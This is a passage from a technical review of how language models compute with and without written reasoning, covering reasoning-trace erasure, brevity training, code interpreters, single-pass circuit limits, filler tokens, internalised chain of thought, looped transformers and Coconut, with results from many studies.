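Yang and colleagues also used a version of Einstein's puzzle, in which a solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in each of five houses and who owns the fish. A model with 25 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens got 97% of these puzzles right with erasure and 25% without it. Guessing would get about 20% right. The comparison mainly shows the effect of the context limit, because the longest trace without erasure had 151,192 tokens.

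They also proved that if a Turing machine solves a problem in T steps using S cells of memory, a transformer with erasure can solve it by generating O(T) tokens with a context of O(S). The timing of the erasures matters. Suppose the machine's state takes 1,000 tokens to write down. Summarizing after every step would keep the context short but add 1,000 tokens per step. If the model instead waits until it has written 1,000 new tokens, the summary adds an average of one token per step, for a total of two. The context then never exceeds about 3,000 tokens. A dynamic scratchpad rewrites the whole state at every step, which takes few tokens for a four-bit counter but would be wasteful for a program with a long list in memory.

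Many problems need much less memory than time, so a short context is enough for them in principle, though the model may still have to generate an exponential number of tokens. Later work has combined the method with other techniques. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) adds a separate memory for storing information. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) reports that training models to mark the structure of their reasoning improves accuracy even without erasure.

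### Asking and training for brevity

In ordinary reasoning, much of the text is explanation, and models can often do without it. Lee and colleagues tested 31 prompts. GPT-4o answered 81% of 500 university-level mathematics questions correctly when told to think step by step, using 586 tokens on average. Telling it to be concise gave 80% with 415 tokens, and telling it not to use proper grammar gave 79% with 189. The two-point drop is about ten questions, too few to say with confidence that brevity reduced accuracy. But when the prompt asked for only the final answer, accuracy fell to 42%. A prompt that suits one model also may not suit another. Restricting Llama 3.3 70B to numbers and equations reduced its accuracy from 74% to 63%.

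Developers can also train models to be brief. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, had the open model Qwen3.5-9B solve each training problem four times, then trained it mainly on the two shortest correct solutions. After two rounds, the model used 34% fewer tokens than the original on 8,983 new problems, and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2% for the original. The comparison limited reasoning to 32,000 tokens, and Lorup's statistical test rules out an accuracy difference of more than one percentage point at that limit.

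To find out which tokens the training had removed, Lorup interrupted the models every 2,048 tokens and made them answer immediately. On the hardest set of problems, 54% of the original model's reasoning came after the point from which every forced answer matched its final answer. This part accounted for 86% of the tokens that training removed.

A developer can't just cut off the trace where the answer stops changing, because finding that point requires knowing the rest of the trace, much as finding the shortest chain of predictions requires knowing the true states. When Lorup stopped the original model as soon as three interrupted answers in a row agreed, the model lost between 2.4 and 9.2 points.

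The concise model did worse than the original on problems that need long reasoning. Lorup let the models continue up to 80,000 tokens whenever they reached the original limit. The concise model then solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hardest problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 49. Competition problems accounted for 15 of the 25, although they made up only about a fifth of the set. The lower limit had hidden the difference by cutting off the original model more often. The training may have contributed, because Lorup generated its example solutions with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which excluded any that needed more.

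The saving also depends on how wordy the model was to begin with. The same training reduced the output of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, by only 1–4%.

Other training methods reward short answers directly. *ExpThink* (2026) lowers the target length for a question only after the model has found a shorter correct answer. Over 300 training steps, responses became 69.4% shorter while accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.5%. The training also rewarded correct answers, so brevity may not have caused the rise in accuracy. Strong fixed penalties for length reduced accuracy. The responses may not stay short. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a reward for short answers at first shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning without reducing accuracy, but the reasoning grew longer again as training continued, mainly in wrong answers.

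These results suggest that shortening a model's reasoning barely lowers accuracy if it removes only explanation, repetition and checks that don't change the answer, but does lower it when it removes steps the model needs. Most of these tests use questions of ordinary length, so they provide little evidence about how the savings change with the size of a problem. For some problems, the number of tokens provably has to grow at least in proportion to the input.

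### Handing the program to an interpreter

A model that can run code doesn't have to write the trace. A program that runs the earlier while loop a million times is only six characters longer than one that runs it twice. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, contrast such a program, whose length is roughly constant, with a written simulation, which grows with the number of iterations. So for any token limit, there is some input for which the program fits and the simulation doesn't. They compare only ways of carrying out the same algorithm, though, and a model without tools might find a shorter one, such as dividing by 16 in the case of the counter.

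The total can also grow if the input isn't in a file, because the model may have to copy it into the code. Everything the program prints goes into the context too, so printing x after every iteration puts the trace back there, even though the model didn't generate it.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measures how much an interpreter helps as a task requires more routine calculation. Each problem has a hidden function of bits, made up of many terms. The model gets the terms found so far and 32 examples. It has to subtract the effect of the known terms from every example, then identify the next term from 220 possibilities. With 255 known terms, that can take more than 8,000 small calculations.

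| Known terms | Opus 4.8 without code | Opus 4.8 with code | Sol 5.6 without code | Sol 5.6 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |

Running a program seems to help a model carry out a method, not just find one. Koplow and colleagues tested this with two smaller Qwen3 models. After a model had solved a problem with 31 known terms by running code, they gave it the next one and switched off the interpreter, but left the successful program and its output in the context. Neither model could carry out the method in text, and both did no better than chance, even with three attempts to revise their answer.

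Code doesn't always work the first time. With 127 known terms, the larger of these models often needed to run code only once, but the smaller one needed several rounds of running and revising to solve the problem reliably. Each round adds another program and its output or error message to the context. The number of tokens then depends on how hard the program is for the model to get right, and very little on how long the program runs.

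## What a single forward pass can compute without a trace

A model that answers a question immediately has a single forward pass to compute the first token of its answer. Longer answers take more passes, and later tokens can draw on earlier ones, but if the first digit of a number is wrong, the whole number is wrong. One pass can do a lot of work in parallel, but it can't do many steps in sequence.

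### AC0 and TC0

Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them, and two of these classes, AC0 and TC0, are useful for describing transformers. In both, the circuit's depth stays constant as the input grows, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length, and a gate can take any number of inputs.

AC0 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates. They can check whether a list contains a 1, and they can add two long binary numbers. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that these circuits can't compute parity or majority for lists of every length.

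TC0 circuits also have threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. This lets the circuits count. To find the parity of eight bits, eight threshold gates check in parallel whether the bits include at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The count is exactly three if "at least three" is true and "at least four" is false, and the circuit checks for one, five and seven in the same way. An OR gate then combines the four results. A thousand bits need a thousand threshold gates but no extra depth. TC0 circuits can also add up a list of numbers, multiply two long numbers and sort.

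The group of problems a transformer can solve depends on the precision of its activations. Li and colleagues proved that a model with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per activation can solve only problems in AC0. If the number of bits can grow slowly with the length of the text, attention can average over many positions and still keep an accurate count, and the model is limited to problems in TC0.

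Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 circuits can't evaluate an arbitrary Boolean circuit or follow an arbitrarily long chain of pointers, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The usual argument that a single pass can't do serial work therefore depends on an unproved assumption.

A theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu from 2024 doesn't need that assumption. It concerns applying L functions in sequence, each to the result of the one before. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, explains that a transformer with L layers must fail at this task when

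B ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

Here n is the length of the prompt, and B is the number of attention heads times the length of their vectors times the bits per number. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, B is 57,344. The inequality then holds only for prompts whose length would take more than 10³⁴ digits to write down. The theorem proves that the limit exists, but it doesn't apply to any text a real model will process.

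AC0 and TC0 also describe how circuits grow with input length, so they don't rule out success at any particular length. A model with 80 layers and a limited context could in principle solve a problem correctly for every input that fits. Experiments are needed to find out how well real models do.

### Long computations that aren't deep

Adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds, and longer lists take more. With threshold gates, the number of rounds doesn't grow at all.

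Following pointers has a partial shortcut, though it looks more serial. In the list from the pointer-chasing example, 3, 5, 2, 1, 4, every position can look up the item its pointer leads to and copy it, all in one round. The result, 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, shows where two hops lead from each position. Doing the same with the new list gives 4, 3, 1, 5, 2, which shows where four hops lead. Each round doubles the number of hops, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of hops, and nobody knows a method that keeps it fixed, although one exists for addition.

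The shortcut also needs a second copy of the list if the transformer attends only to earlier positions. Position 1 points to position 3, which comes later in the text, so position 1 can't attend to it. Positions in the second copy can attend to all of the first.

The list also has to include every place the chain could go. For a loop that repeatedly squares a number, adds 1 and keeps the last ten digits, the list would have ten billion entries. That is far too many for pointer doubling, even though the loop is short to describe.

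### How accuracy falls with the number of steps

Trained models fall far short of what their depth would allow. In the 2025 word-sum test by Sinha and colleagues, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) couldn't get past six numbers without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100.

The same models couldn't even multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with whole-number entries from −9 to 9 without writing out steps. That product takes eight multiplications in parallel, then four additions in parallel. Neither task requires too many sequential steps for a large transformer, so the models evidently hadn't learned to use their layers for them.

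The 2025 study *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* prompted models to reason step by step through straight-line programs of 10 to 50 lines, so its accuracy figures for these programs don't measure direct prediction. But the models sometimes gave only the final result, and those responses accounted for most of the errors (over 95% for GPT-4).

Leaving out the steps didn't always lead to mistakes. When asked to simulate sorting algorithms on long lists, GPT-3.5 Turbo often wrote much less than it did for short ones and just gave the sorted list, which was usually right. GPT-4 also wrote less than Llama 3 70B on deeply nested loops and got more of them right, apparently by recognising the pattern. But accuracy dropped sharply on slightly altered versions of familiar algorithms, such as a bubble sort that sorts in descending order. A correct answer without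 a trace may therefore mean that the model recognised the program rather than ran it.

Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning in August 2026, using three older open models. For GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, a direct answer could have at most 32 tokens and a reasoned one up to 2,048. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, grouped by the number of calculations in the reference solution:

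| Calculations | Problems | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The 7.1% in the bottom row is weak evidence because it represents one problem out of 14. The drop from 53.8% to 18.0% is much better evidence because it is based on hundreds of problems. Memorised answers don't explain the gap between the two methods, which widened from 54 to 60 percentage points for this model when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems. On multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, written reasoning helped each of the three models by less than five points.

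Problems with longer chains of calculations also contain more arithmetic, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The number of layers alone can't explain the failures either, because Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and most of the problems need no more than six calculations.

### Competition mathematics and chains of facts

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Greenblatt tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. Better-known competitions were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of their problems immediately, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised them.

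The prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to give only a number. For Claude models, Greenblatt also wrote "Answer:" at the start of the reply to prevent reasoning before the answer. Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right this way, compared with 90.6% when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro got 47.1%, GPT-5.2 27.0%, GPT-4o 19.2% and GPT-3.5 10.9%.

Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, also from December 2025, converted such scores into human working time. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a strong high-school competitor about 3.5 minutes. That time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of minutes.

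Human working time doesn't show how many steps depend on one another. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses questions that chain several facts, so a model has to find each fact before it can look up the next. One question adds 1900 to the age at which Michael Faraday died, then asks for the birth year of the actor who won the Oscar for a film released in that year. Faraday died at 75, and Jack Nicholson, who won for a 1975 film, was born in 1937.

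Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions. Adding meaningless text before the answer raised these figures to 60% and 34%. With four hops, every model scored at or near chance. GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7% with two hops and 3.9% with three. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he started its replies himself and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some of its reasoning went unreported.

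Models did better when they had to recall several separate facts and add the results, which takes just as much recall but has few steps that depend on an earlier result. The advantage was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. In another test, he put tables of all the possible facts into the prompt, which makes the task much like pointer chasing. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of the four-hop questions. So longer chains are hard partly because the model has to recall the facts, and not only because there are more hops.

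### Measurements from 2026

Some tasks that models failed by direct prediction in 2025 have since become easy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) tested 13 models with reasoning off on expressions with five to seven arithmetic operations and on products of two four-digit numbers. GPT-5.2 got 23.2% of the expressions and 33.2% of the products right, while GPT-5.5 got 99.8% and 98.5%. OpenAI's interface doesn't let testers write the start of the model's reply, so the researchers had less control over how these two models answered. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, got 99.3% of the products right but only 18.9% of the expressions, so a model that can multiply in one pass evidently can't always chain a few smaller operations.

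Programs are harder. *CWM* gives a score of 66.6% for that model's direct answers on the short functions in CruxEval. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 400 cases, mostly from programming contests. Each program had two inputs, one of which led to a longer run than the other. In one case, the main loop ran 5 times for the first input and 1,002 times for the second. The models also had to give the values of several variables partway through the longer run.

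| Model | Reasoning | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Variables mid-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% |

With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B did no worse on longer runs, but it never gave the correct intermediate values. A model that followed the loop step by step would probably do worse on longer runs and get some intermediate values right. Qwen's few correct outputs more likely came from short answers that are easy to guess or from algorithms it recognised. However, giving several variables in a fixed format is also harder for other reasons. The longer inputs also changed the path through the program and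 the size of the numbers, so the results don't isolate the effect of length.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A model can do more computation in its hidden states if the prompt has more token positions. The simplest way to add positions is to put filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the answer, but each token adds a position with its own hidden states.

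In an 80-layer model, 300 filler tokens add 24,000 layer computations, but the longest sequence of dependent computations is still 80 layers. Because filler tokens are fixed in advance, they can't carry information from the top layer back to the bottom, as the tokens in a chain of thought can.

According to Baherwani and colleagues, earlier work by Pfau and others in 2024 found that filler helped on tasks that can run in parallel, but only after special training. Greenblatt found that many newer models benefit without it, and that repeating the question works at least as well for most of them. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. On the competition problems, the results were:

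| Model | Question only | Counting to 300 | Question five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |

Greenblatt had told the model in the prompt that the filler would give it extra space to work on the problem, so he tested whether these instructions caused the gain. Opus 4.5 scored only 45.8% when given the same instructions without the filler. Calling the filler tokens "distractors" made no difference.

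The benefit of repeating the problem or adding filler levels off quickly. On generated arithmetic expressions, Opus 4.5 got 46.2% right when the prompt contained the problem once, 55.1% when it contained it twice and 60.4% when it contained it ten times. Repeating it forty times was no better than ten. With filler that counted to 100, accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 55.5% for counting to 1,000. Some models did worse with filler. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these expressions fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler but rose to 68.3% with repeats.

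Repeating the question may help because a transformer processes text from left to right, so the end of the question isn't available while it processes the earlier parts of the first copy. Every position in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. This explanation is plausible, but Greenblatt's tests don't establish it.

Filler also improved results on chains of facts, where each step depends on the one before. A chain of three facts is short compared with the number of layers in a large model, so extra positions could still help the model find each fact more reliably, or look up the next fact for several possible answers at once. Greenblatt notes that filler can't overcome a limit set by the number of layers, although it can help on quite serial problems that stay within that limit. With four hops, accuracy stayed near chance even with filler.

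Baherwani and colleagues found that the effect varies widely between models and tasks. Counting to 100 improved Opus 4.5's accuracy by 11.2 points on arithmetic expressions and 10.0 on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on the expressions, and GLM-5 didn't gain significantly on either. The largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the expressions, is the least certain. The researchers couldn't insert the filler into that model's reply themselves, and the wide margin of error suggests far fewer than the full 1,000 problems counted towards the score.

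The effect also depends on the type of filler. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the types that were most harmful without examples in the prompt were the most helpful with ten examples. For Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or colours reduced multiplication accuracy almost to zero because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers.

The researchers examined Qwen3-235B's hidden states at the filler positions as it counted the variables in a piece of code. From layer 15 onwards, a simple statistical model could predict the right answer from these states. Its predictions were more accurate when the filler was a list of animals than when it was Fibonacci numbers, and the animal names also helped Qwen more. This fits the idea that Qwen uses the extra positions to work on the question.

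Another experiment shows that extra parallel computation explains at most part of what filler does. On multiplication without examples, filler still helped when the researchers blocked it from attending to anything earlier in the text. Those filler positions had no access to the question, so they can't have been doing any computation on it. The benefit in that case must come from something else, such as a change in how attention spreads over the text.

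Training did not make filler more useful either. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B on multiplication and arithmetic expressions with filler in the prompt. The model came to prefer certain kinds of filler and got better at the tasks, but filler gave it no lasting advantage in tests after training. Fine-tuning on examples with filler also failed.

### Training away the written steps

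Deng and colleagues tried to move the steps into the hidden states. In their first method, from 2023, a model learned from another model's written reasoning to carry out the steps across its layers instead of in tokens. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber used a simpler method. They first trained a model to write out all its steps before the answer. They then deleted a few tokens from the beginning of the steps in the training examples, continued training, and repeated this until only the question and the answer remained.

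With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing any steps, with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on questions and answers didn't get the same model past four-digit numbers. The method also worked to some extent on less uniform problems. Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored above 50% on GSM8K without writing out any reasoning.

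Multiplication is in TC0, so a fixed number of layers can in principle handle it for numbers of any length. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues asked why ordinary training fails to find such a solution. They trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. A two-layer model reached 100% accuracy when it was trained with written-out steps that were gradually removed. With ordinary training, its accuracy stayed below 1%, and using 12 layers didn't help.

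The digits in the middle of the product cause the trouble. The thousands digit, for example, depends on four products of single digits and on what carries over from the columns to the right:

a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀ + carry

Here a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the ones before them, and so on. The carry depends on six more products. Models trained in the ordinary way learned the first and last digits of the answer, which depend on less, and then stopped improving. The successful model learned to store products of digit pairs in the hidden states at earlier positions and retrieve them later with attention.

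Bai and colleagues used this finding to fix ordinary training. They added a second objective that rewarded the two-layer model for having the running sum of each column in its hidden states. The model then reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. Its architecture had already been adequate, but training on questions and answers alone had not taught it the right intermediate values.

Both multiplication studies tested models on numbers as long as those in training, so they don't show that a model trained on nine-digit numbers can multiply ten-digit numbers. A chain of thought can grow with the input, but a model that has internalised its steps has the same number of layers for every input. It can handle longer inputs only if it happens to learn a method whose depth doesn't grow with input length, and nobody knows of such a method for a loop like the repeated squaring.

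Large models have evidently overcome the obstacle for short numbers, since GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly with reasoning off. Their developers haven't explained how the models learned this. It might come from size, more varied training data, or practice with written steps that later became unnecessary.

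## Repeating layers instead of writing tokens

When a model writes a token, it feeds that token back in as input and runs through its layers again. It can also feed a hidden state back through its layers, without adding any text.

### What goes back into the model

In ordinary generation, a fixed vector for the token just written becomes the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method that skips the token and uses the top layer's hidden state at the last position as the next input vector. Hao and colleagues call this hidden state a continuous thought. Special markers switch this mode on after the question and off before the answer.

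A continuous thought takes one position and one forward pass, as a token does, so Coconut saves passes only if it needs fewer thoughts than a written solution needs tokens. Hao and colleagues expected it to need fewer because most words in a chain of thought only make the text fluent, yet the model uses nearly as much compute on each of them as on each of the few that require planning.

A looped transformer feeds the hidden states at every position back through the same layers. Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has eight layers. The first two turn the tokens into vectors, the middle four run in a loop, and the last two produce the probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, the hidden states pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The middle layers receive the output of the first two again on every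 loop, along with their own previous output, because otherwise the result would depend too much on the starting state.

| Method | What goes back in | What the model computes next | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | the chosen token | one new position | every step and the answer |
| Coconut | the last hidden state | one new position | the answer |
| Looped transformer | the hidden states at all positions | all positions again | the answer |

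The last row describes the looped transformer in theoretical work. Huginn combines looping with writing tokens, since it loops before each token of ordinary text. When it adds a token, it can keep the keys and values of earlier positions and loop only the new one. But *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop produces its own keys and values, so the KV cache normally grows in proportion to the number of loops. If each of Huginn's attention heads stores its own keys and values, 32 loops take about 1.4 million numbers per token, more than eight times as many as Llama 3 70B, which has twenty times the parameters. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could overwrite old entries and keep only four loops' worth without scoring lower on a conversation benchmark.

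### Adding 1,024 numbers

As with the sum of eight numbers, the number of written steps can grow with a computation's size (its total number of operations), while the number of repeated layers can grow with its depth (the longest chain of operations that must be done in order). Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, whether by keeping a running total or by adding in pairs. The running total needs 1,023 steps in a row, but adding in pairs needs only ten rounds because all the additions in a round can be done at the same time.

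A model that adds numbers in pairs must hold 512 results at once after the first round. In Xu and Sato's general construction, one wide vector holds the results of all the operations, and the feed-forward network computes a whole level in parallel. The number of weights therefore grows with the size of the computation. If one addition takes p weights, writing out the steps takes on the order of p weights, while computing in hidden states takes on the order of 1,023 × p. Xu and Sato also allow a different model for every input length, so a longer list may require a wider model as well as more rounds.

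In a companion paper, *To CoT or To Loop?*, Xu and Sato (2025) use the input positions as the looped transformer's memory. Looping doesn't lengthen the text, so they assume that the intermediate results never take up more than a fixed multiple of n, the input length. The sum meets this condition. This condition isn't necessary for a chain of thought, because the text grows with every step.

### The same number of loops and tokens

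Xu and Sato also compared looped models with models that write out steps, where the number of loops equals the number of steps and is polylogarithmic, meaning a power of log n. For n = 1,024, log₂ n is 10 and (log₂ n)² is 100.

Repeating the layers a hundred times puts a hundred constant-depth blocks in sequence. A circuit can reproduce a hundred written tokens from a fixed vocabulary with far fewer blocks in sequence. As described earlier, it can replace a chain of log n tokens by trying every possible chain at once. If log n is ten, it can handle the hundred tokens in ten groups of ten, so it needs only ten blocks.

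Xu and Sato proved that a model that repeats its layers (log n)^k times can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, the class that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth (log n)^k can solve. A model that writes the same number of steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). Looping therefore solves more problems in the same number of steps if deeper circuits can solve more than shallower ones, which is a standard but unproved assumption. A chain of thought can still solve these problems by using more tokens. Saunshi and colleagues had already shown that T loops can imitate T written steps when the model always picks the most likely token.

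Xu and Sato trained small models on four tasks to test the prediction:

| Task | Looped transformer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 operations from a mathematical group | 100% with 6 loops | 100% with 32 steps, 0.8% with 16 |
| Deciding whether a path connects two nodes | 99.0% with 6 loops | 100% with 64 steps, 88.2% with 32 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
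| Finding the fewest edits between two strings | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

The number of loops needed for high accuracy on the path and arithmetic tasks grew only logarithmically with input size. On the edit task, written steps eventually overtook loops. Xu and Sato trained each model for its task and started some of the looped models on easier problems, so the results don't show that a general language model would learn the same methods.

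### What random choices add

One advantage of a chain of thought over loops is that it can carry out algorithms that need random numbers. When software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the choice stays in the text and later steps can build on it. In Xu and Sato's comparison, a looped transformer or Coconut model makes a random choice only when it writes part of its answer, and everything in between is deterministic.

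Approximate counting shows the difference. Suppose a logical formula has 20 yes-or-no variables and is true whenever at least one of several groups of conditions is met. Checking all 1,048,576 combinations gives the exact number that make it true, but checking a thousand random ones is much quicker. If 300 of those make the formula true, the total is probably around 315,000. Plain sampling fails if very few combinations make the formula true. A method from the 1980s still works in that case, and in polynomial time it comes within any chosen percentage of the right number, with any chosen probability below 1. Nobody knows a deterministic method with the same guarantee.

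Xu and Sato proved that a chain of thought of polynomial length can approximate some counts that no polynomial number of deterministic hidden iterations can. This result also depends on an unproved assumption, that randomness helps with such problems. They have a related result for random sampling. In a test on colouring the nodes of a network, their chain-of-thought model spread its answers fairly evenly over the valid colourings, while the looped model kept returning a smaller set.

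The disadvantage comes from being deterministic, not from using hidden states. A latent method could also make random choices, as one of the models described below does by drawing its hidden vectors at random.

### Why fewer steps can mean more arithmetic

Repeating the layers for ten rounds takes about ten times as much arithmetic as writing out the running totals in 1,023 steps. Each written step applies the layers to one new position, for a total of 1,023 position updates, while each round applies them to all 1,024 positions, for a total of 10,240. The loop finishes sooner only if the hardware can process many positions at once.

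Hidden reasoning in LLoCoT, the looped model in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, took 0.06 seconds and two forward passes, compared with 2.47 seconds and an average of 81.5 passes for a version of the same base model that reasoned in writing. Over the whole response, however, LLoCoT needed more operations (an estimated 2.8 trillion, compared with 1.7 trillion) and nearly twice the memory.

Looping before every token has no such advantage, because the loops run one after another. In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026), Huginn generated 78.6 tokens per second with 8 loops and 11.1 with 64.

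### Folding many steps into one token

A model could write out only some steps of a computation, such as every fiftieth, and do the rest in its hidden states. Theoretical work on Turing machines describes how this might work and what it would save.

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine that runs for t steps and uses s cells of memory writes about one token per step, but the model must attend to the entire text, and its numerical precision must grow. Later constructions keep the model's size and precision fixed and require it to attend to only about the last s tokens.

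*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) simulates a Turing machine by storing its memory as a queue. At each step, the model reads the symbol at the front and adds one at the back by writing a token. The front is always the same distance back in the text, so attention can find it easily. But a queue moves in only one direction, so simulating a Turing machine, which can move in either, may require cycling through the whole queue for a single machine step. A computation with t steps and s memory cells therefore takes on the order of t × s tokens.

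In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) reduced the number of tokens per machine step by using several queues of different lengths. They split the tape at the machine's current position into two stacks and store each stack in k levels of queues, with the cells nearest that position in the shortest queues. With s = 10,000 and k = 2, the first level has queues of about 100 symbols and the second has queues of about 10,000. Using the first level takes about 100 tokens per machine step. Moving symbols between the levels takes about 10,000 tokens but happens only about once in 100 steps, so it adds about 100 tokens per step on average. In general, a machine step takes on the order of s^(1/k) tokens.

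Zhou and Lu (October 2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, run L of these queue steps inside a looped transformer before it writes each token. Each loop performs one step, and the token records only the state after the last step. This makes earlier symbols harder to find, since most are no longer in the text. They are in the KV cache, but each loop can read only what the same loop stored at earlier positions.

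Zhou and Lu solve this by making each queue one symbol longer than a multiple of L. With a queue of seven symbols and L = 3, for example, the three loops at position 3 carry out steps 9, 10 and 11, which need the symbols that the machine added at steps 3, 4 and 5. Position 1 stored those symbols, one in each of its three loops, so every loop reads the symbol it needs from two positions back. The written trace includes states 9, 12 and 15, but not 10 or 11.

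The number of tokens and the context are on the order of

tokens: t · s^(1/k) / L  context: s / L

For a million steps, 10,000 cells and k = 2, ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| L | Tokens written | Context | Runs of the repeated block | Positions × loops in cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 50 | 2 million | 200 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 million | 100 | 100 million | 10,000 |

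The text shrinks by a factor of L, but the sequential work and the total stored state stay the same.

L can be at most on the order of s^(1/k), or about 100 here. A loop can't read a symbol that the model stored at the same position, so even the shortest queue has to be longer than L. At this limit the formula gives about t tokens for any k. Looping can thus cancel the overhead of the queues, but in this construction the number of tokens still grows linearly with the machine's running time.

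Zhou and Lu also assume that the input is already in the cache, with every symbol stored in the right loop. They don't count the work of putting it there or prove that reading a prompt in the normal way would do so. The tokens are codes for machine states, not words. They ran no experiments, and they present the possible implications for real language models as conjecture.

### Coconut's results

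Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write out all its steps. In each later stage of training, they replaced one more written step with continuous thoughts, starting from the beginning, until only the thoughts and the answer remained. This schedule builds on the method Deng and colleagues used to remove written steps.

They tested the model on GSM8K, the school word problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they made. To solve a ProsQA puzzle, the model follows statements of the form "every A is a B" through a network with many dead ends.

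| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On GSM8K, Coconut used six continuous thoughts where the written solution took about 25 tokens, and it closed two thirds of the accuracy gap between answering directly and reasoning in writing. Pause tokens only add positions, much like filler, so Coconut's ten-point lead over them in accuracy is good evidence that feeding the hidden state back into the model helped.

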